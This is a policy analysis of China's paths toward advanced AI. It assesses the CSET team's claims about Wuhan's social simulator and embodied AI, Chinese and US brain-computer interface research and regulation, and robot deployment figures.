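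A similar idea had already appeared in the Party press. In February 2026 People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng doubted that the present method of training models on human feedback would work for superintelligence. He said it would be better to slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush and lead humanity into irreversible danger. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview in English under the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". Zeng was giving a scientist's opinion, though, and *Qiushi* is a more authoritative source on Party thinking.

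Little seems to have changed in November. On the 26th Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to China's secret services, wrote on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper that institutions were lagging behind technology. He wanted faster legislation on AI. But the dangers he described, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), were deepfakes, manipulation and biased algorithms, and he wanted a national AI system to detect threats. At about the same time, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* ridiculed a New York Times essay for predicting that Beijing would panic over AI and clamp down on its own companies.

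If senior officials believe in an intelligence explosion, as the *Qiushi* article may indicate, they have a reason to want limits on AI and also a reason to want to reach one before the Americans. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's 2025 argument that China was not racing rested partly on the fact that its policy advisers did not expect AGI soon. That argument gets weaker as writers in the Party's own journals start to take the possibility seriously.

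## The claim that Wuhan and embodied AI are China's other path to AGI

Most of the debate about China's AGI ambitions concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek. A team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thinks this focus is a mistake. William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources, Huey-Meei Chang and their colleagues argue that American companies have bet on language models while China also funds systems that learn by acting in the world. If one of those systems reached AGI first, Americans who had watched only language models would be taken by surprise. Two team members who attended AGI events sponsored by the US and British governments in early 2025 report that the other participants treated "language model" and "AI" as the same thing.

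The technical argument starts from the point that language models learn about the world second-hand, from text, images and video that people have made. Max Riesenhuber, a Georgetown neuroscientist who has written with the team, says that the words in such a model are not grounded in experience, and that the model has to infer their meaning from their relations to other words. An embodied system instead learns by acting, observing the result and correcting itself. In theory, it can draw on as much data as the world contains, learn social skills from the people around it, and pass on what it learns to every machine of its kind.

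### What is in Wuhan

Hannas, Chang and Daniel Chou set out the best-known version of the claim in *Wuhan's AI Development* (May 2025). They describe two groups of researchers, both with headquarters in Beijing and branches in Optics Valley, a technology zone in Wuhan.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads the first group. In May 2021 it announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform" with Huawei and the zone's managers, and in December it opened a laboratory, Wuhan AI Research, with a planned staff of 200. The group's main product is Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles several kinds of data.

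Peking University leads the second group, which opened its Wuhan institute in November 2022. The chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, a computer vision specialist who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 and became founding director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. His Wuhan institute is building what it calls a "large-scale social simulator". The developers' statements suggest that it works roughly like this:

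1. It collects data about individuals, groups and public services.
2. It builds a virtual, three-dimensional copy of a place and fills it with software agents that stand for residents, companies and institutions.
3. Each agent has "values", numerical guidelines that give it motives, and the agents interact.
4. Officials try out a policy in the virtual city and look at the predicted effects before they try it on real people.
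5. The AI learns from all this activity and becomes more intelligent.

Only the fifth step has much to do with AGI, and it is the least documented. When Hannas and his co-authors first describe the developers' belief that such data will bring about AGI, they cite an earlier paper of their own and a Forbes article. The Peking University-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (September 2025) later gave them some support. It described a virtual copy of 200 square miles of Optics Valley, where AI learns to handle real problems in simulated traffic and markets. So the developers do have this aim, but the institute said the system was meant to improve city planning and emergency response.

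The reported uses are modest. When version 1.0 launched in October 2024, Global Times reported that seven schools in the zone had used the simulator for bullying alerts, fitness assessments and virtual reality classrooms. China Daily's *OVC works with Peking University on intelligent social governance* describes an April 2023 plan for a local base to apply such technology, with 31 major tasks to deploy by the end of 2027.

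| Part of the project | Documented as running | Planned or only claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan AI Computing Center | Open since 2021, with about 300 companies reported as users in 2024 | |
| Zidong Taichu | Version 3.0 | Its developers' goal of AGI, and their claim that it reasons more like a person |
| Social simulator | Version 1.0, in use in seven schools | A virtual society of millions of people that reliably predicts the effects of policy |
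| AI throughout the city's daily life | Many separate business and public services | A single system that learns from all of them |
| Spread to the rest of China | | The CSET team's forecast, if Wuhan succeeds |

The computing centre is also small, with a capacity of 400 petaflops (400,000 trillion operations per second) in September 2024. If that figure refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals about 400 Nvidia H100s, roughly half of what a foreign data centre can now rent to Chinese companies without an American licence. Hannas and his co-authors cite a projection that the whole city would have 75 times as much capacity in 2025, but that total covers several centres, which have many other users.

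The evidence for a national rollout is indirect. A slogan about serving the whole country comes from the website of Wuhan AI Research, which isn't the institute that builds the simulator. The authors also say that China's main science funding agency confirmed state backing for the simulator, but the passage they quote is a general call for research on simulated environments and doesn't name Wuhan. Their better argument is that Beijing often tests a technology in one city before spreading it, and has used Wuhan this way in the past. In September 2025 a Peking University team went there to study an "Optics Valley Model" of AI governance, according to the university's iGCU (*Professor Wang Dong's Research Team Conducts Survey in Wuhan*, 2025). The visit shows interest in copying Wuhan, but not a decision to do so.

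Hannas and his co-authors also fear that the simulator will become a tool of political control. They link it to the "city brains" that Chinese police and planners use to monitor urban life. Zhu denies the connection and calls his system a general-purpose agent on the scale of a society. But he has said that it could monitor the movement of people through large cities. The worry about surveillance is therefore reasonable, even if the project contributes nothing to AGI.

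### The wider case for embodied AI

In December 2025 the team, joined by Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, extended the argument to the whole country in *China’s Embodied AI* (2025). The authors gathered Chinese government notices, press reports, conference programmes, company websites and scientific papers, and arranged the official material in a timeline. Besides Beijing's 2023 measures on general AI, it includes:

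- industry ministry guidance from November 2023, which asked for a humanoid robot "brain" built on large AI models
- a grading guide from October 2024 for embodied systems, whose fifth and highest stage is AGI
- a Beijing plan from February 2025 to develop more than 100 key technologies, deploy about 10,000 embodied robots and build a local industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) by 2027
- the premier's annual work report of March 2025, which named embodied AI for the first time
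- a Communist Party Central Committee meeting in October 2025, which chose it as one of a handful of technologies to speed up

The paper then lists innovation centres in nine cities. Beijing's centre has released a standard set of robot training data, and Shanghai's aimed to collect 10 million records of physical actions by the end of 2025. In Wuhan, a group that includes the robot maker AgiBot set out to build the country's largest collection centre for such data.

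The scientists quoted include some of the most senior in China. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University writes that embodied intelligence will push AI towards AGI. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls embodied intelligence "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence". Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is more cautious and names three possible routes: models trained on big data, embodied models and copying the brain.

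To measure research activity, the team searched two databases for papers from January 2022 to September 2025 that had at least one author in China and "embodied AI" or a similar phrase, in English or Chinese, in the title or abstract. The number of papers rose almost continuously from mid-2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua had the most, with 43, and the top 12 institutions had 199 in total, counting a joint paper once for each institution.

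That is not many for nearly four years of work. The method also can't distinguish growth in the field from the spread of a fashionable label, because it would miss a 2022 robotics paper that didn't use the word "embodied". The paper includes no comparable count for the United States or for Chinese papers on language models, so the figures cannot show that China favours this path more than others do.

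### Funding, belief and results

The argument combines three claims. China funds embodied AI, Chinese scientists believe it leads to AGI, and it really does lead there.

The first is true, as the plans and centres in the December report show. The amount is much less certain. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that perhaps 30% to 40% of Chinese government spending on AGI goes to alternatives to large models. He based this on the number of funding items in official documents, and admitted that nobody knows the sums. If a ministry funded four projects on alternatives at 1 million yuan each and six on large models at 100 million each, the alternatives would be 40% of the items but less than 1% of the money.

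China also has good reasons unrelated to AGI to fund robots. Zilan Qian thinks the state mostly wants embodied AI to make up for a shrinking workforce (*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*). In ChinaTalk's staged debate *An anon asks the question*, a sceptic points out that some Chinese AGI projects planned data centres with just 1,024 GPUs, and that the industry ministry had put AGI in the same category as the metaverse.

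The second claim also has good evidence behind it, some of it from outside CSET. Qian, who worked separately, found company founders, academics and state-backed laboratories describing much the same loop, in which an AI predicts what will happen, acts in the physical world and learns from the result. Zheng Nanning, who supports the idea, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by President Xi. The five-year plan of March 2026 promotes embodied AI and calls for exploring paths to AGI in the same sentence.

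But the belief is less uniform than the CSET team's quotations suggest, because the team chose statements in favour of embodiment and did not survey the field. Qian found no consensus on a single path. DeepSeek shows no clear interest in embodiment, Zhipu centres its work on coding agents, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, whom the CSET team also cites, expects large models to remain the foundation. Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026) reports that the two main themes of the Beijing Academy's annual conference in June 2026 were software agents and world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. Embodied AI and brain-inspired AI had their own sessions.

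Scientists who run institutes also need funding, and may describe their work in ways that help them get it. Zhu complains that entrepreneurs use the term AGI to raise money, but in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* he calls his own virtual child, Tongtong, "really the first AGI agent". Tongtong does household chores in a simulated world and is nowhere near human level across most cognitive tasks, so Zhu must be using "AGI" to mean a style of research. In *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, Hannas and Chang dismiss doubts about terminology, telling Kuo that thousands of documents show Chinese writers using 通用人工智能 and "AGI" interchangeably. They may be right, but Zhu's example shows that the English term can also be used very loosely.

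Nobody has yet produced direct evidence for the third claim. Near the end of the December report, the CSET team concedes that the research may only produce more useful robots, because embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI". They credit this point to Riesenhuber, who also supplied their argument about grounding. A useful test would be to compare two similar systems on unfamiliar tasks, one trained by acting in Wuhan and the other without that experience. The Wuhan institute has published no such comparison.

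Wuhan also fits the theory poorly. The real world is useful for training AI because it contains things that no programmer thought of, whereas a simulated city contains only what its builders and their data put there. The CSET team defines embodiment to include virtual environments, so the simulator counts, but most of the advantages the team claims for embodiment depend on contact with the real world.

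Robots do have that contact, but they gather experience slowly. AgiBot's data factory in Shanghai has just over 100 robots. If each works ten hours a day for 300 days a year, they record 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, of experience annually. People operate these robots by hand, so the data largely records human skill. Beijing's 10,000 robots would collect about 100 times as much. This is the best reason to think China's lead in manufacturing could matter here.

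### Language models since the reports

The team's case also depends on language models reaching a limit. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) warned against relying entirely on one path. In December 2025 the team listed the models' faults as false statements, limited reasoning, and severe weaknesses in generalising and in representing time and space.

The complaint about language models' reasoning has become less convincing. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, and American companies make similar claims about their AI research. Much of this work is easy to check by running the code, so success at it does not prove that a language model could manage a kitchen or understand a family quarrel. Hannas told The Washington Times that human-level AI will have to be embodied "sooner or later", and he could still be right. But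 language models might first automate the research that leads to better robots, which would give the company ahead in software the advantage in embodied AI too.

The two paths are also much less separate than the team suggests. Zhu himself has described his relationship with large models as "symbiosis", with the models providing perception and memory. The industry ministry wants large models built into robots. The May report cites AgentSociety, a simulated society from Tsinghua, one of the universities that helped build the Wuhan system, as a sign that work on the simulator continues. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes its simulated people as "LLM-driven", meaning that large language models control them. *Large-Scale Social Simulators* (Piao and Li, 2026) describes a general shift in the field from hand-written rules to language models. Interest in embodiment also extends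 beyond China. Google DeepMind is building world models, and Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known Western AI researchers, argued for an embodied approach in 2023.

Qian suspects that Western observers could also make the opposite mistake of overlooking relevant research. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai says its system feeds records of its own work back into training and discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The laboratory presented this as research on capable agents and did not mention recursive self-improvement. An analyst who searched Chinese documents for "AGI" or "embodied" would miss it.

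Critics of the team have mostly challenged its view of China's national aims and have said little about Wuhan. *China's AI strategy adoption over AGI* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues, like Chan, that Beijing puts adoption ahead of AGI. Eric Schmidt drew a similar contrast in the summer of 2025, saying that American companies were too fixated on AGI. Hannas and Chang replied in an article for CSET that China is pursuing both, and that its scientists see no conflict between them. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a factory robot as proof that China has no interest in AGI, but it doesn't help show which robots will lead to AGI.

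The team's recommendations require much less evidence than its theory does. The team asks Washington to monitor Chinese research more broadly, test Chinese claims against results and fund more than one approach. Translators and analysts cost very little compared with a data centre, so the monitoring would be worth paying for even if embodied AI had only a small chance of leading to AGI first.

### From Georgetown to Washington

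The team's claim had grown stronger before journalists took it up. In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), the team neither ruled out AGI nor considered it especially likely. A year later, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* found that most Chinese papers were about routine applications, but that enough dealt with precursors of AGI to take China's ambitions seriously. By May 2025, the team wrote that DeepSeek's success confirmed a race to AGI and that China's national government shared the goal. The note for that sentence cites DeepSeek's description of itself on a website and the team's 2023 study. In August, Hannas and Chang wrote that China had already taken concrete steps to merge AGI with practical AI "on a city-wide scale", although the documented uses of the simulator were in seven schools.

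Newsweek profiled the Wuhan report, and CSET relayed the story in *China’s next level AI could overtake US new report*, along with a call from Hannas for competing approaches. By the end of May, the business intelligence company AMPLYFI was telling its customers in *How Wuhan’s social simulator reshapes competitive intelligence strategy* (2025) that China had "quietly deployed" another pathway to AGI, though nobody knows whether the simulator is one.

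The team also gave a presentation to senior American officials, which The Washington Times described in July 2025. The article covered Wuhan together with the team's work on brain-computer interfaces, and opened with a Chinese race to merge "man and machine". It reported that the system "will migrate" throughout the surrounding province, whereas in May the team had said the project would spread if it succeeded. The article did include Hannas's warning that his spending estimate was uncertain. Hannas also testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee at a hearing on intellectual property theft, cybersecurity and AI.

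Michael Kuiken of the USCC, who had proposed the Manhattan Project for AGI, made a looser version of the claim. Six days after its first article, The Washington Times quoted him as saying that Chinese engineers would look for "alternative pathways" because American export controls had constrained them. He did not mention Wuhan or embodiment, and his remark would apply equally well to DeepSeek's efforts to get more out of fewer chips. Qian agrees that the chip shortage makes embodied AI more attractive to Chinese researchers, but the shortage cannot be the whole explanation, since Zhang Bo began working on the idea in the 1980s.

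## Brain-computer interfaces

The Georgetown team that wrote about Wuhan also sees brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) as one of China's routes to AGI, and it briefed American officials on both subjects. Others in Washington worry more that BCIs will make better soldiers, or that China could use them to control minds. But most implants in human trials so far are medical devices that help paralysed people move a cursor or a hand.

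### What the devices can do

Brain cells signal to each other with small electrical pulses. Electrodes pick these up, and software trained on one person's patterns turns them into commands. A paralysed patient might repeatedly imagine moving a hand left and then right until the software can tell the two apart. Some BCIs work in the other direction and stimulate the brain with electric currents.

The cheapest way to record brain activity is electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp. It needs no surgery, but the skull blurs the signal. Jennifer Wang, a neurotechnology specialist, compares EEG to listening to a concert through walls. She and the neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber assessed Chinese research for the Georgetown team's *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024).

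In one common EEG method, the user sees a grid of squares that flicker at different rates. Looking at a square produces a matching rhythm in the brain, which software uses to identify the user's choice. By 2023, Tianjin University had a grid of more than 200 squares.

Engineers measure the speed of a BCI in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two options. Riesenhuber says conventional EEG methods transmit from a few bits to tens of bits per minute, and that machine learning has since raised the rate at least tenfold.

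Implants get a clearer signal because they sit closer to brain cells. Elon Musk's Neuralink threads 1,024 electrodes into the brain and decodes more than 10 bits per second, according to CzechCrunch's *Stačí pomyslet a počítač poslechne*. That is like picking the right target out of 1,024 every second. The Shanghai company NeuroXess lays a metal mesh on the brain's surface and reaches 5.2 bits per second, which is like picking the right target out of about 37 every second.

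Trials of brain implants are small; Neuralink's has 21 participants. Chinese teams have started ten implant trials since early 2025. NeuroXess tested its fully implanted system on a 28-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, who could use it to control a computer on his first day of training and later steered a wheelchair. The Wire China's *China Applies its Industrial Playbook to Brain Chips* (2026) describes two of the company's patients playing chess against each other in June 2026 from beds in different cities.

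Many BCI implants fail after the first year because the signal fades or the battery gives out, according to *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created. In 2021 the Commerce Department cited an estimate that 15% to 30% of people cannot produce brain signals strong enough to operate a BCI.

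### China's plans

Beijing wants to build a BCI industry. A July 2025 national strategy named BCIs a "future industry" and set goals for 2030, including at least two or three world-leading companies. The March 2026 five-year plan lists neurotechnology among the industries of the future, alongside quantum computing, robotics and fusion power, according to Hindustan Times' *China wants to get inside your head*. Hospitals have had standard national fees for BCI treatments since 2025.

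In March 2026, Chinese regulators approved an implant from the company Neuracle that helps people with spinal injuries move a hand. It has only eight electrodes, which rest on the surface without entering the brain. According to Neurotech Reports, the health insurance agency gave it a billing code within 48 hours.

NSCEB warns that the United States has no implantable BCI on the market. This is true of implants that read what a patient intends to do, but wrong by the commission's own definition, which includes devices that only send signals into the brain. Deep brain stimulators do this, and they have been approved in the United States to treat tremor since 1997.

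China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for BCI research in February 2024 that include a category for "augmentative" BCIs, which improve perception, thinking or movement in people with normal abilities. Hannas and his co-authors call this an unambiguous statement that cognitive enhancement is a goal of Chinese research. But the passage they quote only defines the category, as an ethics code must do for any research it regulates. The guidelines are good evidence that officials expect such research, but much weaker evidence that they are pushing for it.

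### Counting papers and reading job advertisements

The Georgetown study is the most detailed public survey of Chinese work on BCIs for healthy people. The team built its collection of papers in four steps:

1. It searched for "brain-computer interface" in English and Chinese and found 1,562 papers from 2020 to 2022 with a Chinese affiliation.
2. Wang and Riesenhuber separately judged whether each paper showed "current or potential use" of BCIs for cognitive enhancement beyond restoring lost abilities. They agreed on 106, and the team added 35 from other sources.
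3. The team followed the co-authors and references of these papers to 717 more, of which it kept 543 after the experts' review.
4. It added 25 Chinese-language papers by prominent authors and removed 46 in a final check, which left 663.

A similar review cut 346 patents to 114.

"Potential use" is a broad test, since almost any better electrode for patients might one day serve healthy people. The team also relaxed its standard after the first round and kept 109 papers that only one expert had judged relevant. Following co-authors from one relevant paper to the next is a good way to find the people in a field, but it doesn't measure the field's size well. The first round, in which the two experts agreed on about 7% of the papers, is the better guide to size.

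Tianjin University had the most papers, with 95, and the military's National University of Defense Technology had 24. About 84% of the papers had no foreign co-authors. Most of the research used EEG, and Riesenhuber and Wang found a surprisingly large number of papers on detecting emotions. They conclude that China's non-invasive research is comparable to that of other advanced countries and that its work on implants is approaching global standards. They did not analyze American papers in the same way, so the counts cannot show whether China is unusually interested in enhancement.

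*Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push*, an article in China Brief, published by the American think tank the Jamestown Foundation, studies a Beijing laboratory through its job advertisements. Liao Xiangke, a major general in the PLA, leads Qiyuan Lab, which says it has 1,000 to 2,000 staff. Between June 2022 and February 2025, the lab advertised for neuroimaging specialists and for scientists trained in both biology and computing. By March 2025, it was seeking brain-computer interface interns and someone to supervise an animal testing facility.

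Job advertisements show what a laboratory intends to work on, even if it publishes nothing else, because it has to describe the skills it needs. They don't show how many people it hired, how much it spends or whether the research succeeds. A laboratory that is still looking for interns and someone to run its animal facility is probably at an early stage.

China Brief says Qiyuan appears to be the Chinese laboratory most focused on BCIs, but also reports that Liao named large language models as the lab's primary focus in November 2024. It notes that almost no current employees identify themselves on a professional networking site, and suggests that some of their work may be sensitive. That is plausible at a laboratory run by a general, but the sensitive work could equally be on language models.

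### Soldiers and drones

NSCEB says countries could use BCIs to control swarms of drones "at the speed of thought". It cites a 2019 magazine article about American military research and a Red Cross blog post on whether BCIs can comply with the laws of war. Chinese researchers are also working on the idea, and Wang found that they want BCI methods that control drones and swarms better than existing computer algorithms do.

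Riesenhuber calls this work "gimmicks at this point", because a healthy person can control a drone faster by hand. Choosing one of eight commands requires three bits of information, so at 30 bits per minute, a typical rate for older EEG systems, each choice takes six seconds. Pressing one of eight buttons takes about a second. An implant as fast as Neuralink's could match that speed, but an army would have to perform brain surgery on healthy soldiers so that they could choose commands without pressing a button.

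Monitoring soldiers is more realistic. A headset that detects fatigue or lapses of attention in a pilot needs far less information than one that steers an aircraft, and Riesenhuber considers today's data rates high enough for this. Such a headset would modestly improve safety, and any air force could have one.

The United States has pursued the same military goals for years, often in public. In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, revealed that a paralysed man with a brain implant had directed three simulated aircraft at once. In 2019 it funded six teams to build BCIs that able-bodied troops could use without surgery, and listed controlling drones and cyber defence systems as possible uses. NSCEB credits DARPA and the National Institutes of Health with driving the field for two decades.

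China's military interest in BCIs is therefore not unusual. The Georgetown study excludes military applications, so it can't show which country's armed forces are ahead. China differs more from the United States in its civilian policy. It has one national strategy and quick approval and payment for BCIs, while at least six American agencies fund or regulate them without a common plan.

### "Purported brain-control weaponry"

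In December 2021 the Commerce Department put China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes on the Entity List. The Federal Register's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) explains the decision in one sentence, citing a "body of information" that the academy and its institutes use biotechnology to support the Chinese military, "to include purported brain-control weaponry".

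The department published none of this information and did not elaborate, as Janes' *US blacklists more Chinese entities* noted at the time. The rules require "specific and articulable facts" for a listing, but officials from several departments weigh those facts in private and decide by majority vote. The institutes on the list study subjects such as toxicology, microbiology, blood transfusion and veterinary medicine. None of their names refers to the brain, and the rule does not connect any particular institute with the alleged weapons.

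It is unclear what the weapons are supposed to do, because "brain-control weaponry" could mean weapons that a brain controls, like the drones above, or weapons that control brains. According to a digest by the Indian think tank CCAS, a senior American official mentioned gene editing, human performance enhancement and "brain machine interfaces" to reporters, which suggests the first meaning, but many people naturally understood the phrase in the second sense. The word "purported" also leaves open whether the weapons exist.

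The listing did not depend on this allegation. The academy belongs to the PLA, so the broader claim that it uses biotechnology for military purposes is easy to believe, and that claim would be enough to justify restricting its American supplies. The government may well have classified evidence about brain weapons, but it has made only the phrase public.

There is little scientific support for the fear that brain implants could be used to control an enemy. Electrical stimulation can change a person's mood, and a centre at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai is working on implants that would treat depression this way. But a surgeon has to put the electrodes in the right place, and doctors have to adjust the current to the patient. Someone who hacked an existing implant could perhaps harm its user, a danger the Commerce Department asked about in 2021, but very few people have one.

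The better-founded worry is that employers, schools or the police will read people's mental states without meaningful consent. A headset can already give a rough estimate of attention, tiredness or mood. Chinese schools tried headbands meant to measure pupils' concentration, but stopped after criticism in the media. CzechCrunch reports that Beijing's plans include monitoring the attention of drivers and workers in mines and power plants. Such monitoring could prevent accidents, but it could also let managers see which workers are distracted.

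In May 2026 a US senator proposing to ban Chinese technology that poses an unacceptable security risk cited BrainCo, a Hangzhou company that reportedly tested headsets on students at a Boston school in 2019. NSCEB points out that China has no privacy rules specifically for neural data. The US has no federal law on it either. The MIND Act, the subject of CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data*, would have the Federal Trade Commission study the problem.

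### Merging people and machines

The claim linking BCIs to AGI is the most speculative of the three. Hannas and his co-authors describe a "merger" of human and machine intelligence as one of three Chinese paths to advanced AI, along with large models and copying the brain's structure. They think this merger "could snowball into a form of general intelligence" in the longer term. NSCEB adds that brain data could train the next generation of AI models.

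There is good evidence that some Chinese scientists believe in merging humans with AI. Ming Dong of Tianjin University, who has more papers in the Georgetown collection than anyone else, said in 2019 that a blend of human and computer "without barriers is the inevitable future", The Washington Times reported. Gao Xiaorong of Tsinghua University expects people to interact with superintelligence through BCIs. The founder of NeuroXess also wants to merge people with AI. But Musk has long described the same goal for Neuralink, so the ambition is not unique to China.

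It is much harder to see how merging human brains with AI would produce AGI. A faster connection might help a person use an AI system, but people already read, type and talk to these systems fairly quickly. A machine that had to wait for a human brain at every step would also be slower than one that worked alone. The Georgetown paper predicts practical uses for BCIs well before any contribution to AGI.

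Decoded commands from brain implants would add little to the data used to train AI. If all 21 people in Neuralink's trial used their implants for eight hours a day at 10 bits per second, they would produce about 276 megabytes of decoded commands in a year, while developers train large language models on many terabytes of text. The raw recordings from the electrodes would be far larger. Researchers might one day use them to learn something about how brains learn, but nobody has yet shown that training on them gives an AI system broader abilities.

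NSCEB wants shared databases so that researchers can understand why implants fail, learn more about the brain and train the next generation of AI models. Better data would probably help medicine, but the paper offers no evidence that a country with more brain recordings would reach AGI sooner.

Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks the larger market for BCIs may eventually be in enhancing healthy people. But she doubts that anyone is close to achieving this and compares it to science fiction for now, according to Capital's *Noua cursă tehnologică dintre SUA și China*.

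### From export controls to an investment ban

The US government considered controlling BCI exports before it listed the military academy. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of emerging technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States", and in November 2018 the department named BCIs as a candidate. Most of the roughly 13 comments it received on BCIs warned against broad controls or controls that allies did not share.

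In October 2021 the department asked about BCIs again, in a notice by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021). It asked whether they could give the United States or an adversary a "qualitative military or intelligence advantage", how American companies compared with foreign ones, and whether controls would damage American leadership. The notice listed better decision-making and operating crewed and uncrewed vehicles as possible military uses. If the department had decided to control BCIs, the law would have required licences for exports to every country under an American arms embargo, including China.

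Industry mostly opposed export controls on BCIs. Blackrock Neurotech, an American implant maker, stressed the humanitarian value of its devices, and carmakers said they hoped to use BCIs in systems that prevent crashes, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Could Harm Innovation, Use of Brain-Computer Tech, BIS Hears* (2022). At a Commerce Department conference in February 2023, company leaders warned against "deemed export" rules, which require a licence to share technology with certain foreigners inside the United States. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, said, "People not born in the U.S. built this industry" (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). The companies had a commercial interest in avoiding controls, but their point about foreign researchers is serious.

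No export rule specific to BCIs appears to have followed, but on 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed to bar Americans from most new private investments in Chinese companies that develop or produce BCIs. Congress had told the Treasury to regulate investment in five other technologies, and the Treasury used its discretion to add biotechnology, including BCIs, according to Mayer Brown's *Treasury Releases Proposed Rule To Implement COINS Act* (2026).

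The US Treasury's proposed investment ban would cover implants, headsets and their software, whatever their purpose or performance (Inside BCI, *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment*, 2026). The same rule would prohibit investment in quantum sensing only for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance uses. An American fund could back a Chinese company that makes quantum sensors for hospitals, but not one that makes a headband for insomnia. Americans could still buy shares in listed companies if they gained no special say in how the companies were run.

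The Treasury lists BCI development among the biotechnology risks to national security, and admits that its restrictions could harm public health and American businesses. It asked the public how to target the rules but did not ask about BCIs specifically. Comments closed on 7 December, and final rules are due by mid-March 2027.

The Treasury could fit the ban more closely to the evidence by limiting it to companies that work with the Chinese military or police, as it did for quantum sensing. A broad ban is easier to enforce, because the same headset can monitor a patient or a prisoner and an investor cannot always know who will buy it. But a broad ban would do little to stop the research. Beijing's city government set up NeuCyber, a leading implant company, and Alibaba backs another, StairMed. BrainCo recently raised about $280 million in a round co-led by Walden International, a venture firm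 founded by Intel's chief executive, according to The Indian Express' *What is BrainCo, the Chinese startup taking on Neuralink*. The ban would keep American funds out of such rounds, but Chinese investors could replace much of the money.

It would also do nothing about the delays at home that worry NSCEB. The commission wants clearer approval rules, a way for Medicare to pay for implants and an office to coordinate the agencies. It warns that new neurological treatments take 11.1 years on average to win approval, a figure that Axios' *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry* (2026) repeated. That figure is weak evidence about implants, because it comes from a paper on drug development and implants go through a separate process for devices. The commission's evidence on funding is stronger. The BRAIN Initiative, the main source of federal money for neurobiology, has lost about half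 its budget in three years, and its authorisation runs out in 2027.

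## Humanoid and industrial robots

Unlike the BCI industry, which still has very few customers, robotics is a large business, and China already leads it. That lead worries US officials for four main reasons: American factories could come to depend on Chinese suppliers, someone could use networked robots to spy on their owners or sabotage their work, the PLA could send robots into battle, and Chinese companies could gather data about the physical world that American AI developers lack.

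### Factory arms and humanoids

Most working robots are industrial arms that repeat a programmed movement, such as a weld. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, about nine times as many as American factories, which installed almost 38,500. These figures come from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), an annual count by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. At the end of 2024, China had 2,027,000 robots in use, as China Daily (2025) reported from the previous count, and the United States had 393,700, according to Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025).

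China also has far more factory workers than the United States. IFR puts China at 166 robots per 10,000 factory workers. The United States, with roughly 12.8 million manufacturing workers, has about 300 per 10,000. Chinese industry as a whole is therefore less automated than American industry, despite its large number of robots.

The market for humanoids, which have a human-like head, torso and arms, is much smaller. The table shows approximate shipments by the three largest makers, all Chinese.

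| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,200 | 9,700 | 4,600 |
| Unitree | 4,200 | 7,000 | 4,200 |
| UBTech | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| All makers worldwide | 13,000 | 22,000 | 16,000 |

The 2025 figures come from the research firm Omdia, and the 2026 figures from Counterpoint Research, as reported in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Some of the numbers were converted from market shares. Omdia credited Tesla, Figure and Agility, the best-known American makers, with about 150 humanoids each in 2025.

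Counts of humanoid robots are rough. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Companies also disagree about whether robots on wheels are humanoids; AgiBot includes them in its total, but Unitree thinks they should not count. China still leads by a wide margin in every count, and Smart Analytics puts Chinese makers' share of the market at more than 97%, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

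### What humanoids do without an operator

About a third of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 were for entertainment, 27% for research and data collection, and 19% for guiding visitors in public places. Only 12.8% were for manufacturing and 4.9% for logistics, according to Counterpoint's figures in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The manufacturing share amounts to about 2,800 humanoids in six months, while factories worldwide install roughly 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same length of time.

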